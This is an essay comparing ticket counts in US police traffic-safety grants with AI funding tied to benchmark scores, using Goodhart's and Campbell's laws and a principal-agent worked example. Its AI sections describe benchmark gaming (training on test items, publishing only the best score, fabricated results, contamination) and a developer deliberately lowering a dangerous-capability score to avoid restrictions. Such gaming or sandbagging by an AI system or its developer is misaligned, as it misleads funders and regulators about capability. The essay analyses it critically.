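# Ticket counts as a police grant measure, and what they suggest for AI funding tied to benchmark scores

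## Counting outputs, paying for results, and testing AI models

Governments often pay for results they cannot easily observe, so they count something related instead. Federal highway safety grants in the United States pay police officers to work extra traffic patrols. The grants aim to reduce road deaths, but since fiscal year 2010 states have also reported the number of tickets and arrests made on those patrols. Police forces in several countries have falsified or padded such counts. Public bodies that fund, buy from or regulate developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. They want models that do useful work without causing harm, but the easiest measure to get is a test score.

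The Utah Highway Safety Office uses grant money to pay police officers for overtime shifts spent looking for speeding drivers. Under the office's *Speed Enforcement Overtime Guidelines* (2022), an officer should make about two contacts an hour, and if she makes fewer she has to explain why in the comments section of her report. She can leave for a crash and still be paid for the whole shift, provided she is back looking for speeders within 30 minutes. The office's *Annual Report FY 2025* gives totals for overtime patrols of all kinds: 7,064 shifts, 34,090 hours, 65,882 vehicles stopped, 29,341 tickets (the grants call them citations) and 47,682 warnings. The average shift therefore lasted 4.8 hours, with about nine stops and four tickets. That is 1.9 stops an hour, just under the rate the office recommends for speed patrols.

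### From the roadside to the federal agency

Each of the four tickets leaves a record outside the police department, because the driver has a copy and a court or clerk has to deal with the fine. A warning usually leaves no court record, and in Utah's totals warnings outnumber tickets by more than three to two.

At the end of a shift, the officer records her work in a log. The Utah Highway Safety Office's form for seat belt patrols has blanks for vehicles stopped, citations, warnings and contacts per hour. The officer signs a statement that the information is correct, and a supervisor or team leader also signs. Indiana pays for similar patrols through its Comprehensive Highway Injury Reduction Program, or CHIRP. CHIRP's *Officer Activity Sheet* (2025) has a row for each type of offence and boxes for the contact rate per hour and the officer's total pay, but the statement the officer signs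 covers only the hours. The instructions for an older version, *Officer Activity Sheet* (2020), describe the supervisor's signature as a second verification of the activity. A supervisor who was not in the car can verify the activity only against other records, such as copies of the tickets or the dispatcher's radio record. Most of the 2025 checklist is about completeness, such as whether the boxes are filled in and whether the weekday matches the date.

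The department then reports to the state. In Utah, it must do so within 21 days of the last patrol of an enforcement period and keep the officers' forms for four years in case of an audit. The Utah Highway Safety Office also compares the places and offences in the officers' reports with the places and causes of crashes. The office should notice a patrol on the wrong road this way, but it would probably miss an invented ticket with a plausible time and place.

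Last, the state reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that runs the grants. Federal regulations (eCFR, *Administration of the Highway Safety Grants*) require the state to send an annual report within 120 days after the end of the fiscal year and to include citation information from enforcement campaigns. By this point, thousands of logs have become a few lines in a table. Federal officials and auditors have a right to see the underlying records, but they have to ask for them. Small errors get through. Utah's 2025 table for speed patrols lists 2,284 speeding citations and 2,260 speeding warnings, and gives the total of the two as 2,284. The error is harmless, and the grand total beneath it is correct, but anyone who added up the row would have found it.

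The officer and the driver are best placed to know whether a stop took place. Later readers depend on the officer's entry unless someone compares it with a record the officer did not write.

### Outputs and outcomes

A ticket is an output, something an organisation does and can count. An outcome is the result the funder wants, which here is fewer deaths and injuries. *Traffic Safety Performance Measures for States and Federal Agencies* (Hedlund, 2008) set out the measures that NHTSA and the states had agreed on. It called the counts of enforcement "activity measures" and noted that other fields might call them output measures. The three activity measures were seat belt citations, speeding citations and impaired-driving arrests, each counted only on grant-funded patrols. Hedlund placed measures of behaviour between activities and outcomes, chiefly the share of drivers whom observers see wearing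 a seat belt. The reasoning is that officers write tickets, drivers then change what they do, and fewer of them die, so a count of tickets covers only the first step.

The distinction is easy to lose in practice. The Utah Highway Safety Office puts its tables of tickets, warnings and arrests under the heading "Outcomes". In the same report, when discussing young drivers in fatal crashes, the office concedes that its efforts look successful by internal metrics but that "crash data has not yet reflected the impact of those efforts".

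Hedlund gives several good reasons to count outputs anyway. Complete national data on road deaths arrive so late that an agency must wait about 18 months to judge a programme that began in January. In a small state, one bad crash can change the annual figure by a tenth. Deaths also depend on how much people drive, the state of the economy, and the design of cars and roads, none of which a police department controls. Ticket counts are available quickly and at least respond to what officers do.

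In Bay St. Louis, a small city in Mississippi, traffic deaths are almost useless as a measure of whether a police grant worked. The state's Office of Highway Safety (MOHS) drew up an agreement to pay the city's police for about 659 hours of extra patrols in fiscal year 2026. The city had no speeding deaths and no deaths of unbelted occupants in 2022, the baseline year, so the agreement's goal is to keep both at zero. If the city succeeds, that figure won't show whether the patrols contributed.

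### Reporting a number, setting a target for it, and paying by it

A funder can ask for a count and do nothing more with it. It can also set a target, a stated level the measure is expected to reach. Or it can make funding conditional, releasing, withholding or renewing money according to the measure. People on both sides of the argument about police grants tend not to distinguish these three uses, which create quite different pressures.

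At the federal level, states have mostly just had to report the activity measures. Hedlund expected them to set goals for deaths, injuries and seat belt use, but only to report their tickets and arrests. A state's share of the main grant depends on population and road mileage, not tickets, according to *Section 402 State and Community Highway Safety Grant Program* (2025) from GHSA, the association of the state highway safety offices. NHTSA's *Uniform Procedures for State Highway Safety Grant Programs* (2025) has since dropped the three activity measures from the required set for plans starting in fiscal year 2027, though states may still adopt their own.

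Terms can be tighter further down the chain. The MOHS agreement for Bay St. Louis sets a target of at least 27 seat belt citations and 94 speeding citations in the first quarter, and 109 and 378 for the year. The city is paid about $35 an hour and earns nothing extra for a ticket. But the quarterly minimums are part of the agreement, which the state may end for noncompliance after giving the city a chance to correct the problem, so the city could in principle lose its grant if it falls short. Utah has a milder version. To qualify for certain kinds of overtime money, departments must show that they have met performance measures, and the Utah Highway Safety Office says they typically do so with past enforcement reports and hours worked.

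A quota is narrower than a target, because it is a number of tickets, stops or arrests that an individual officer must produce. The Bay St. Louis figures bind the department, and they would become a quota only if a police chief divided them among the officers. That would be easy to do, since 94 speeding tickets over a quarter of the year's hours is one ticket every hour and three-quarters. Utah's rate of two contacts an hour applies to individual officers, but it is a recommendation, and they can meet it with warnings. The 2020 CHIRP instructions come closer to a quota, since their checklist includes whether the officer has met a rate of three contacts an hour. They also define a contact as a person, so two tickets for one driver count once.

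### Four ways a count can rise

Suppose Bay St. Louis reports 450 speeding tickets next year instead of 378. The simplest explanation is that officers patrolled harder and caught more speeders. An AI developer's score can also rise because of real improvement, when better training makes a model more capable in general.

The other possibilities are forms of gaming, which means raising a measure without a matching gain in the outcome. One is effort substitution, where an organisation moves real work from tasks the funder does not count to tasks it does. A police department might take officers off crash investigations to write tickets, and an AI developer might spend its training budget on exam-style questions and neglect long, untidy office tasks that no test covers. Another is selection, which means choosing easy cases or reporting only the best of several results. An officer can park where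 the speed limit drops and nearly everyone is over it, though few people crash there, and a developer can test ten versions of a model and publish only the highest score. A third is fabrication, which means recording an output that did not happen. An officer might enter a ticket for a driver she never stopped, or a developer might announce a score from a test it never ran.

These all look the same in the total of 450, but they leave different evidence. A fabricated ticket has no driver and no court file. Tickets from the bottom of the hill are all genuine, so an auditor who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong; the problem shows in where they cluster. Effort substitution is even harder to find, because the damage is in work that nobody was counting. An audit that finds no fabrication therefore does little to rule out the other problems.

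### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A tester gives the model each task with standard instructions and marks its answers. A program checks multiple-choice answers against a key and tests code by running it, while longer answers may need a human grader or a second AI model. The score is usually the share of tasks the model got right, so 870 correct answers out of 1,000 make 87%. Allowing several attempts per question, more computing time or a web search often raises the score, so two scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if the tests were run under the same conditions.

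The developer usually runs the first tests itself and publishes the results when it releases the model, much as a police officer fills in their own log. Academic groups, specialist testing companies and government institutes also run tests, often after release. Unlike a police supervisor, who can't repeat a traffic stop, they can put the same questions to the same model again.

Repeating the test does not help if the benchmark's questions or answers were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. Developers train models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where benchmark questions also circulate. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out, and it will do so just as reliably the second time. Contamination only partly fits the four ways above. Deliberately training on the test is an extreme case of effort substitution, but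 contamination can also happen by accident, which inflates the score without anyone intending it.

The usual remedy is a held-out test, made of items that the developer has not seen and cannot train on. But when a tester sends the questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer may be able to keep a copy, and the tester then has to rely on the developer's promises to keep the test held out.

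A developer's funding, contracts, and permission to train or release a model can all depend on scores of this kind. In South Korea's state AI programme, test results help determine which teams keep their support. A public buyer can set a minimum score for a contract or rank bidders by their results. A rule or a company's own safety policy can base permission to train or release a model on what the model can do. In that last case the incentive may be reversed, because a developer whose model faces restrictions if it proves too good at, say, breaking into computers has a reason to game the test by lowering the score.

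Police departments have decades of experience with countable outputs, and auditors and statisticians have examined some of the results closely. AI developers differ from police departments in what they produce, who can check it and how much money is involved. Which parts of the police experience should a funder of AI developers expect to see repeated?

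## What federal highway safety grants ask police to count

The main federal highway safety grant introduced ticket counts as figures to report, and some state and local agencies have turned them into a number of tickets they expect officers to write per hour.

### How the money reaches a patrol

The main grant is named after Section 402 of title 23 of the U.S. Code. Congress created it in 1966. Each state runs its programme through a highway safety agency that answers to the governor. Companion grants under Section 405 pay for work on national priorities such as seat belt use and impaired driving.

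The U.S. Code's *Highway safety programs* section sets the formula for dividing Section 402 money among the states. Three-quarters is divided by population in the latest ten-year census and one-quarter by miles of public road, and each state gets at least 0.75% of the total. A state with 3% of the people and 5% of the road mileage would get 3.5% of the money, however many tickets its officers wrote.

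To receive its full share, a state needs a programme approved by the Secretary of Transportation. Without one, the Secretary withholds at least 20% of the state's money until it fixes the problem, and gives the withheld money to other states if it has not done so by July 31. Approval rests largely on a three-year plan in which the state sets targets, explains why they are reasonable and describes how it will spend the money to meet them. The state must also assure the Secretary that it will take part in national enforcement campaigns and keep up "sustained enforcement" of the laws on impaired driving, seat belts and speeding. Federal law therefore requires states to enforce traffic laws but does not specify how much enforcement they must do.

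Cities, counties and tribal governments must spend at least 40% of a state's Section 402 money unless the Secretary of Transportation grants a waiver. The U.S. Code also bars states from using the grant for speed and red-light cameras outside school and work zones. So on most roads, a state that wants to use its grant to catch speeders has to pay for officers' time.

In the preamble to a 2018 rule on grant procedures, NHTSA gave an example of how a state might plan seat belt patrols. Suppose a state finds that an unusual number of people die without seat belts in its rural southeast. It can tell NHTSA that it intends to pay for overtime patrols in the ten places around a certain city where the fewest people buckle up, and estimate the total cost. It does not need to name every police department at that stage. Once NHTSA approves the plan, the state signs agreements with individual departments,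 which schedule the shifts.

The state then recovers its costs from NHTSA by submitting vouchers at least once a quarter. Under the regulations in the eCFR, a voucher must show the project agreement number, the amount claimed, the permitted use it falls under, the portion going to local agencies and the rate at which the state matches federal money. NHTSA must reject a voucher that is missing any of these items. None of them concerns tickets or stops, and a four-hour shift costs the federal government the same however many tickets the officer writes.

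Tickets can still bring in money another way. Grant recipients normally have to put income from a federally funded project back into the same kind of work, but the eCFR exempts fines. When an officer on a grant-paid shift writes a speeding ticket, state and local law determine where the fine goes. A town that keeps part of the fine has a financial reason to want more tickets, apart from the terms of the grant.

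### The 2008 list and the 2012 law

NHTSA and the state safety offices made the 2008 agreement in response to complaints that nobody could tell what the grants achieved. Department of Transportation auditors had asked for better measures in 2007, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had raised similar questions. Hedlund reviewed the states' annual plans and found that one state used 4 measures, another used 115, and no measure appeared in every plan.

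Few states used ticket counts as a measure before the 2008 agreement extended the practice to all of them. Only four states used speeding citations in their annual plans, and four used citations for driving while intoxicated. GHSA recommended ten measures to its members, none of which counted enforcement. NHTSA suggested three measures based on citations or arrests, as part of a longer list of optional measures.

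The agreed list had 14 measures: ten outcomes, one measure of behaviour and the three activity measures. The outcomes were mostly counts of various kinds of deaths, which come from crash records. The behaviour measure was observed seat belt use. The three activity measures came from "grant activity reporting", meaning the logs and summaries of the agencies that received the money.

Hedlund described the list as the general consensus of an expert panel, not its unanimous opinion, and the panel does not seem to have considered the ticket counts ideal. In the passages on seat belts, alcohol and speeding, he wrote that some measure of the amount or intensity of enforcement would be valuable "if one can be defined". NHTSA had already hired a research institute to develop more comprehensive measures by May 2009. In the meantime, tickets and arrests on grant-paid shifts were available because officers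 already recorded them. Hedlund also warned against using the listed measures to compare states or localities that differed in other ways.

All states and territories accepted the list voluntarily, beginning with their plans for fiscal year 2010. Congress gave it legal force in 2012 with the Moving Ahead for Progress in the 21st Century Act (MAP-21). Under the original wording, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code, the measures the Secretary required for the first plans, which covered fiscal year 2014, were "limited to" those in the 2008 report. For later plans, the Secretary was to coordinate with GHSA in revising the set.

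This wording made the list mandatory, but it limited what NHTSA could require in the first year and let the agency change the list afterwards. In 2014, NHTSA and GHSA added a fifteenth measure, the number of cyclists killed.

MAP-21 required each state to set a numerical annual target "for each performance measure". Taken literally, that would have included tickets and arrests, which were on the list of measures. But NHTSA kept to the 2008 understanding that states would set goals for outcomes and behaviour and only report their enforcement counts. The distinction became important when a drivers' group complained about quotas.

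### The motorists' complaint in 2018

The National Motorists Association, which campaigns for drivers, wrote to NHTSA while the agency was revising its grant procedures. The letter did not arrive through the normal channel for public comments, but NHTSA considered it substantive enough to add to the official file and answer in the 2018 rule.

The association wanted NHTSA to judge highway safety programmes by safety results and to stop using activity-based goals, which it compared to ticket quotas. It proposed spending more of the grant money on driver education, including advanced skills for new drivers, and requiring states to review their speed limits. It also suggested spending on road improvements, which NHTSA did not take up because the law does not allow these grants to pay for road construction.

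NHTSA made no change. It wrote that it could not waive the requirements set by law. States had to sustain enforcement as a condition of Section 402 money. They also had to base their plans on the measures in the 2008 report, which included seat belt citations, speeding citations and impaired-driving arrests, and take part in at least three national enforcement campaigns a year. NHTSA added that decades of research had shown high-visibility enforcement, which combines concentrated patrols with publicity, to be one of the most effective safety programmes. It also noted that states did not have to submit targets for citations and arrests, and that "no State submitted a target for violations and arrests in its grant applications".

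Most of this reply was accurate. Congress had required enforcement and national campaigns, and NHTSA had no power to replace them with driving lessons. But NHTSA overstated its argument about the measures. The law had tied only the first round of plans to the 2008 report, and by 2018 that round was several years old. NHTSA could not have waived the requirement to have measures, but it could have worked with GHSA to remove the three that the motorists disliked, and it did remove them seven years later.

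The last point, about targets, is the strongest evidence that Washington was not setting ticket quotas, but it applies only to state grant applications, which describe what a state plans to do with its federal money as a whole. States later sign separate agreements with their police departments, and the reply did not address what those contained. The motorists were worried about how many tickets an officer has to write on a shift. A state could leave tickets out of its federal targets and still put a ticket number in its agreement with a town.

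### What became of the three measures

NHTSA began its first comprehensive revision of the list in 2024. It held 57 listening sessions with 78 participants, mostly from government agencies, and then a public session online in August. Seventeen organisations sent written comments. According to NHTSA's January 2025 notice, six commenters asked it to drop the activity measures and to avoid any measure that encouraged quotas. The six included the Fines and Fees Justice Center, the League of American Bicyclists, the Policing Project at New York University and AASHTO, the association of state highway and transportation officials. Another of the six, the Center for Policing Equity, asked NHTSA to replace the old activity measures with new ones covering less traditional kinds of enforcement.

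AASHTO's requests were somewhat at odds. It wanted the ticket counts removed, but it also joined GHSA and another association in asking NHTSA to limit performance measures to results that state safety offices directly control. A safety office has far more influence over the number of tickets written on shifts it pays for than over the number of traffic deaths. NHTSA agreed with AASHTO about the ticket counts but rejected the argument about control.

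The new list applies to the three-year plans that states had to submit by July 1, 2026, so it has governed their programmes only since the federal fiscal year began in October. The table shows what happened to each of the original 14 measures.

| Measure in the 2008 list | Type | Status from fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic deaths | Outcome | Required of every state |
| Serious injuries | Outcome | Required of every state |
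| Deaths per mile travelled | Outcome | Required of every state |
| Deaths of unbelted vehicle occupants | Outcome | Required of every state |
| Deaths involving a driver over the alcohol limit | Outcome | Required of every state |
| Speeding-related deaths | Outcome | Required of every state |
| Pedestrian deaths | Outcome | Required of every state |
| Motorcyclist deaths | Outcome | Required if the state's plan addresses the problem |
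| Drivers aged 20 or under in fatal crashes | Outcome | Required if the state's plan addresses the problem |
| Deaths of motorcyclists without helmets | Outcome | State may adopt it |
| Observed seat belt use | Behaviour | State may adopt it |
| Seat belt citations on grant-paid shifts | Activity | State may adopt it |
| Impaired-driving arrests on grant-paid shifts | Activity | State may adopt it |
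| Speeding citations on grant-paid shifts | Activity | State may adopt it |

In the notice, NHTSA said it shortened the list to reduce paperwork and give states more flexibility. It gave no reason specific to ticket counts and did not concede that the old measures had encouraged quotas.

Every measure on the required list is now an outcome. This addresses the motorists' 2018 complaint, but NHTSA also dropped observed seat belt use, which nobody had said encouraged quotas. It was the measure that linked officers' work to deaths. States must still conduct an annual seat belt survey under a separate part of the law, so the data will still be collected. There is no equivalent for speeding. The League of American Bicyclists and the Vision Zero Network asked for a measure of actual driving speeds, but NHTSA declined to create one at the national level.

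Ticket counts remain in the annual report on national campaigns and in any plan where a state chooses to keep them as its own measures. For the annual report, the regulations in the eCFR still give citation information as an example of what to include. The old requirement was much broader, covering every grant-paid enforcement shift in the year.

A state that does so may face stricter terms than before. In 2018 states could report speeding citations without setting a target. Since 2021 the law has required every performance measure in a plan to have a target showing "constant or improved performance", and NHTSA repeated in its notice that this applies to all measures. On a literal reading of the current rules, a state that adopts speeding citations as a performance measure must set a numerical target for the next three years, and if "improved" means more tickets, it cannot plan for fewer.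 A state could avoid this by keeping its ticket counts outside the formal plan, and we expect most would prefer that.

Little has happened since to change this. A 2026 NHTSA rule amends the same grant procedures, but it covers how states document public consultation. Congress may make a larger change. GHSA's *Bipartisan House Surface Transportation Reauthorization Bill Places Greater Emphasis on Prioritizing Safety* (2026) describes a House highway bill that would merge Sections 402 and 405 into a single grant and add speeding to the national priorities. GHSA welcomed the bill's emphasis on measurable safety outcomes. The House transportation committee approved the bill 62 to 2 in May, with $5.7 billion for NHTSA's highway safety programmes over five years, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It had not become law by September, when Congress extended the existing programmes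 until December 11, 2026, as APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026) reports.

NHTSA has moved away from counting tickets but still supports enforcement. In a keynote speech to GHSA, it endorsed "returning to vigorous, effective traffic enforcement" and promised to re-engage with the police. States will therefore keep paying for patrols, and will still need a way to tell whether the officers on them are working.

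### From a yearly total to an hourly rate

A state that pays for overtime by the hour has good reason to check that officers spend their shifts looking for dangerous drivers. Officers' logs already record their stops and hours, so stops per hour is the obvious measure.

In *The Demand for Money Behind Many Police Traffic Stops* (2021), Mike McIntire and Michael Keller of the New York Times found that at least 20 states had evaluated police performance by traffic stops per hour. Honolulu's rate was four contacts an hour, twice what Utah recommends.

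At four contacts an hour, an officer has 15 minutes per contact. If a stop takes ten minutes, she has five minutes to find the next driver. That may be easy on a busy road with many speeders. On a quiet road, or one where earlier patrols have persuaded people to slow down, she can meet the rate only by moving elsewhere or stopping people for smaller offences.

A warning usually counts as a contact, so these rates are milder than a ticket quota in that an officer can meet them without fining anyone. But a driver who did nothing dangerous still has to pull over. Some states prohibit ticket quotas, but those laws may not cover a rate that counts any contact.

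The Mississippi agreement with Bay St. Louis is stricter in a different way, because warnings do not count towards its quarterly minimums. Under the federal reporting requirement, every state had to collect separate figures for seat belt and speeding citations, the two categories for which Mississippi set its minimums. States did not have to set such minimums. We think the federal list probably influenced Mississippi's choice, although a state could easily have chosen the same categories on its own.

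### Is this a federal quota?

Under the terms of the federal programme, the grants are not ticket quotas. Critics sometimes describe them that way, and NHTSA is right to deny it. Tickets don't affect the formula or the vouchers, and the agency did not require ticket targets even when it required ticket counts. A state whose officers made no arrests on grant-paid shifts would have had to report a zero, and might have faced difficult questions about whether it was meeting its duty of sustained enforcement, but no rule set a minimum it had to reach to keep its money.

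The clearest financial pressure is the state's on the police department, as in the Bay St. Louis agreement and Utah's conditions for certain overtime money. Individual officers may also feel pressure, since overtime is extra pay and a supervisor who has to justify the grant has reason to give the next shift to someone with good numbers. None of this appears in the state's application to NHTSA.

We think NHTSA's denial is therefore accurate but incomplete. For 16 years the agency asked states to count tickets and arrests on every grant-paid enforcement shift and told them the count was important for tracking progress, but let them decide what to do with it. A state official who had to collect the number, and who knew that federal officials would read it, could reasonably conclude that a higher number was better. The federal requirement made local quotas easier to write and justify, though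 it was not itself a quota.

A broader criticism of NHTSA concerns its influence on policing, regardless of what its grants ask police to count. *The Invisible Driver of Policing* (2024), by the legal scholar Farhang Heydari, traces the agency's history and argues that it has long encouraged police to use traffic stops to fight crime as well as to prevent crashes. One example is a programme called Data-Driven Approaches to Crime and Traffic Safety, which maps crashes and crimes together and directs patrols to places that have many of both. The League of American Bicyclists objected to the programme when NHTSA rewrote its grant rules in 2023, arguing that nobody could easily tell genuine traffic stops from pretexts for a search.

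NHTSA replied that the programme was not part of the highway safety grants and that grant money could pay only for traffic safety. It also said it would demand repayment if it found that a state had used the money for discriminatory pretextual stops. That finding would depend on why officers stopped people, which a count of stops does not record. In the same proceedings GHSA, which represents the offices that receive the grants, complained that NHTSA's guide to effective safety measures encouraged too much investment in enforcement, so evidently not all states were asking for more patrols.

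### Arrest counts in Justice Department grants

The Justice Department had a similar dispute over the Edward Byrne Memorial Justice Assistance Grants, which support state and local police, courts and other criminal justice work. Recipients had to report on their activities, including the number of arrests.

Inimai Chettiar, Lauren-Brooke Eisen and Nicole Fortier of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, criticised these questions in *Reforming Funding to Reduce Mass Incarceration* (2013). They observed that the department asked how many people the police had arrested but not whether crime had fallen, and how much cocaine officers had seized but not whether anyone had screened the people they arrested for addiction. They worried that police would read the questions as a sign of what the federal government wanted and make arrests accordingly. They proposed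 measures closer to the results the public cares about. The department later revised its questions and stopped using arrest counts as a measure.

As with Section 402, the number of arrests did not determine the size of the grant. Congress had set a formula based on population and violent crime, so the police statistic that affected a city's share was its number of recorded violent crimes. A higher number brought in more money.

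## Why a paid count draws effort away from its purpose

The Brennan Center worried that police would take a question about arrests as a request for more of them. Social scientists have long studied that kind of response, and in the 1970s Donald Campbell and Charles Goodhart each proposed a law describing it. Economists later modeled when paying for a count does more harm than good.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

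Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate their own programmes, wrote his law about social indicators such as crime rates and school test results. The more people rely on an indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The figure becomes less accurate, and the work it measures gets worse. Both happened in his example of some American cities that judged their police by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and some of the confessions were probably false. The share of solved crimes went up, and the burglars who confessed to the most crimes got the best deals.

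In another of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid the contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. They argued that everyone had agreed that the goal was a higher score on that test. An AI developer that trained a model on a benchmark's questions could argue the same if its funding contract mentioned only the score.

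Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, was making a narrower point about controlling the money supply. In 1970 the Bank found a stable relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. It used this finding to argue that it could lift its limits on bank lending and control the money supply through interest rates alone. The limits were lifted in 1971, and over the next two years the money supply grew far faster than the relationship implied. *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) attributes much of this to the banks, which now competed so hard for large deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. In a footnote to a 1975 conference paper, Goodhart joked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains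 that the law concerns real relationships, rather than coincidences, that depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

Suppose a state finds that towns where police write more speeding tickets have fewer crashes, and starts basing police grants on ticket counts. Under Goodhart's law, the link between tickets and crashes may break down even if every ticket is genuine, because the grants change which roads officers choose to patrol. Campbell's law covers that case as well as invented tickets and the harm that pointless stops do to policing.

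Most people know a shorter version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. McIntyre (2000) credits this restatement to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was following Keith Hoskin. The restatement is broader than anything Goodhart wrote. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, offers the thermostat as a counterexample, since it both measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. He advises targeting what you care about, not something you believe is related to it. He also asks people who want targets without quotas, as he used to ask about university admissions, how measuring a result and acting when it is unsatisfactory differs from having a quota. NHTSA could answer that it set no target for the ticket counts, but Mississippi would find the question harder because it wrote minimums into its agreement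 with Bay St. Louis.

### One task with a measure and one without

In economics, a principal pays an agent to do work. For a long time, economists modeled the agent as having a single task, so stronger pay incentives meant more effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled an agent with several tasks. They had in mind the argument over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

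Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof uses the example of a homeowner who hires a builder. She can check whether he finishes on time but cannot measure how careful he is. He doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, and he is equally happy to spend them on speed or on care. If she pays him a fixed price, she can ask him to divide his time sensibly and he has no reason to refuse. If she adds even a tiny bonus for finishing early, only hurrying earns him extra money, so he puts all his time into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done without any care is worthless to her, so the best contract is a fixed price, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

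The assumptions are strong, and few jobs become worthless as soon as one part of them suffers. Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude more generally that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same time. The opposite holds when doing one task makes the other easier. An officer watching for speeders at a junction with many crashes is also nearby when a crash happens, so rewarding tickets does less damage there.

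On an ordinary shift, a traffic officer writes tickets but also investigates crashes, answers calls and writes reports. This mix of duties made Washington State troopers a natural test of the theory for *Multitasking, Incentives, and Police Officer Behavior* (Reeves, 2024). Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and rewarding results more strongly in the first. A grant-paid overtime patrol devoted entirely to speeding comes close to that design. Utah's 30-minute limit for crash calls, for example, limits how much other duties can compete with speed enforcement. But the officer still decides where to park and whom to stop, and a ticket count does not distinguish good choices from bad ones.

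### A worked example

George Baker, another economist, studied this second problem in 1992. In his model, the measure rewards some useful work but in the wrong proportions. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives a two-task version simple enough to solve by hand.

Suppose an officer spends a1 units of effort stopping speeders at dangerous sites and a2 units ticketing drivers for equipment faults, such as a broken tail light. The strain on her is (a1² + a2²)/2, so each extra unit of either kind is more tiring than the last. The funder gets 4 units of value from each unit of a1 and none from a2, but it can see only the number of tickets, which is a1 + 2a2. Equipment faults are so easy to find that each unit of effort spent on them produces two tickets instead of one.

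The officer receives b for each ticket. Real grants seldom pay per ticket, so b can also stand for what one more ticket is worth to her in future overtime, or to her department in renewed funding.

She adds effort until the last unit costs her as much as it earns. At dangerous sites, an extra unit costs a1 and earns b, so she chooses a1 = b. On equipment, an extra unit costs a2 and earns 2b, so she chooses a2 = 2b. So whatever the pay rate, she puts twice as much effort into broken tail lights as into dangerous sites, and equipment tickets make up four-fifths of the count.

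The surplus is the value to the funder minus the cost of her effort. Her pay cancels out, because the funder loses what she gains. The surplus is therefore 4b − (b² + 4b²)/2, or 4b − 2.5b². It is highest when 4 − 5b = 0, which gives b = 0.8 and a surplus of 1.6. If the funder could watch her all day and direct her effort, it would choose a1 = 4 and a2 = 0, for a surplus of 16 − 8 = 8. Paying by the ticket, even at the best rate, produces a fifth of that surplus.

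| Pay per ticket | Effort at dangerous sites | Effort on equipment | Tickets | Value to funder | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| Funder directs all effort | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

At a rate of 2, the funder pays 20 for work worth 8 to it, and the officer keeps 10 after the cost of her effort. Even if the funder took that 10 back by cutting her basic salary, it would still be 2 worse off than if it had not paid for tickets at all. Yet an evaluator could easily call the scheme a success, since the officer writes more tickets and does more work at dangerous sites than at a rate of 0.8. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general pattern, in which a metric that can improve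 a system becomes useless or harmful when people optimize for it too heavily.

The problem doesn't show in the ticket totals. The officer writes four tickets both at the best pay rate and when the funder directs all her effort, but the surplus is five times as large in the second case.

In general, the best pay rate achieves a share of the possible surplus equal to the squared cosine of the angle between two arrows, one for the funder's value and one for the count. Here the arrows are (4, 0) and (1, 2). Multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives 4 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 4. Squaring that and dividing by the squared lengths of both arrows gives 4² / (16 × 5) = 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. The share is 1 if the arrows point the same way and zero if they are at right angles, in which case no pay rate does any good.

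A small change in the counting rule can therefore have a large effect on the best pay rate and the surplus. Indiana's 2020 instructions counted two tickets for one driver as a single contact. If a rule like that halved the credit for equipment work, the count would become a1 + a2 and the angle would shrink to 45 degrees. The best pay rate would then be 2, the rate that did so badly before, and the surplus would be 4, half the maximum.

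Gibbons, following Baker, warns against choosing a measure because it has moved closely with the outcome in the past. Two figures can rise and fall together because outside events affect both, and paying for one may still do little for the other. Across existing AI models, for example, a benchmark score might track usefulness closely because larger models do better on both. Paying for the score would still be risky if developers could easily raise it without making their models more useful.

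The example simplifies in three ways that make paying for tickets look better than it should. First, as Gibbons notes, the cost formula leaves out competition between tasks, but an officer looking for broken tail lights has less time for the dangerous junction. Second, an officer who earns nothing per ticket does no work in the example, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, more realistically, that people do some work willingly. Third, the surplus doesn't include what drivers pay for the useless tickets.

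### What a pass mark changes

When a grant sets a minimum, tickets no longer all earn the same amount, because the value of each depends on how many the department already has. The Bay St. Louis agreement sets a minimum of 94 speeding citations for the first quarter and would pay roughly $17,000 over the other three quarters. Suppose that missing the minimum raised the chance of losing that money by ten percentage points. If the police had 90 tickets on the last weekend, the four they lacked would together protect about $1,700 of expected funding, or about $430 each, and the 95th would protect nothing. If they had only 50 by then, a few more honest tickets would also protect nothing, because the department would still miss the minimum.

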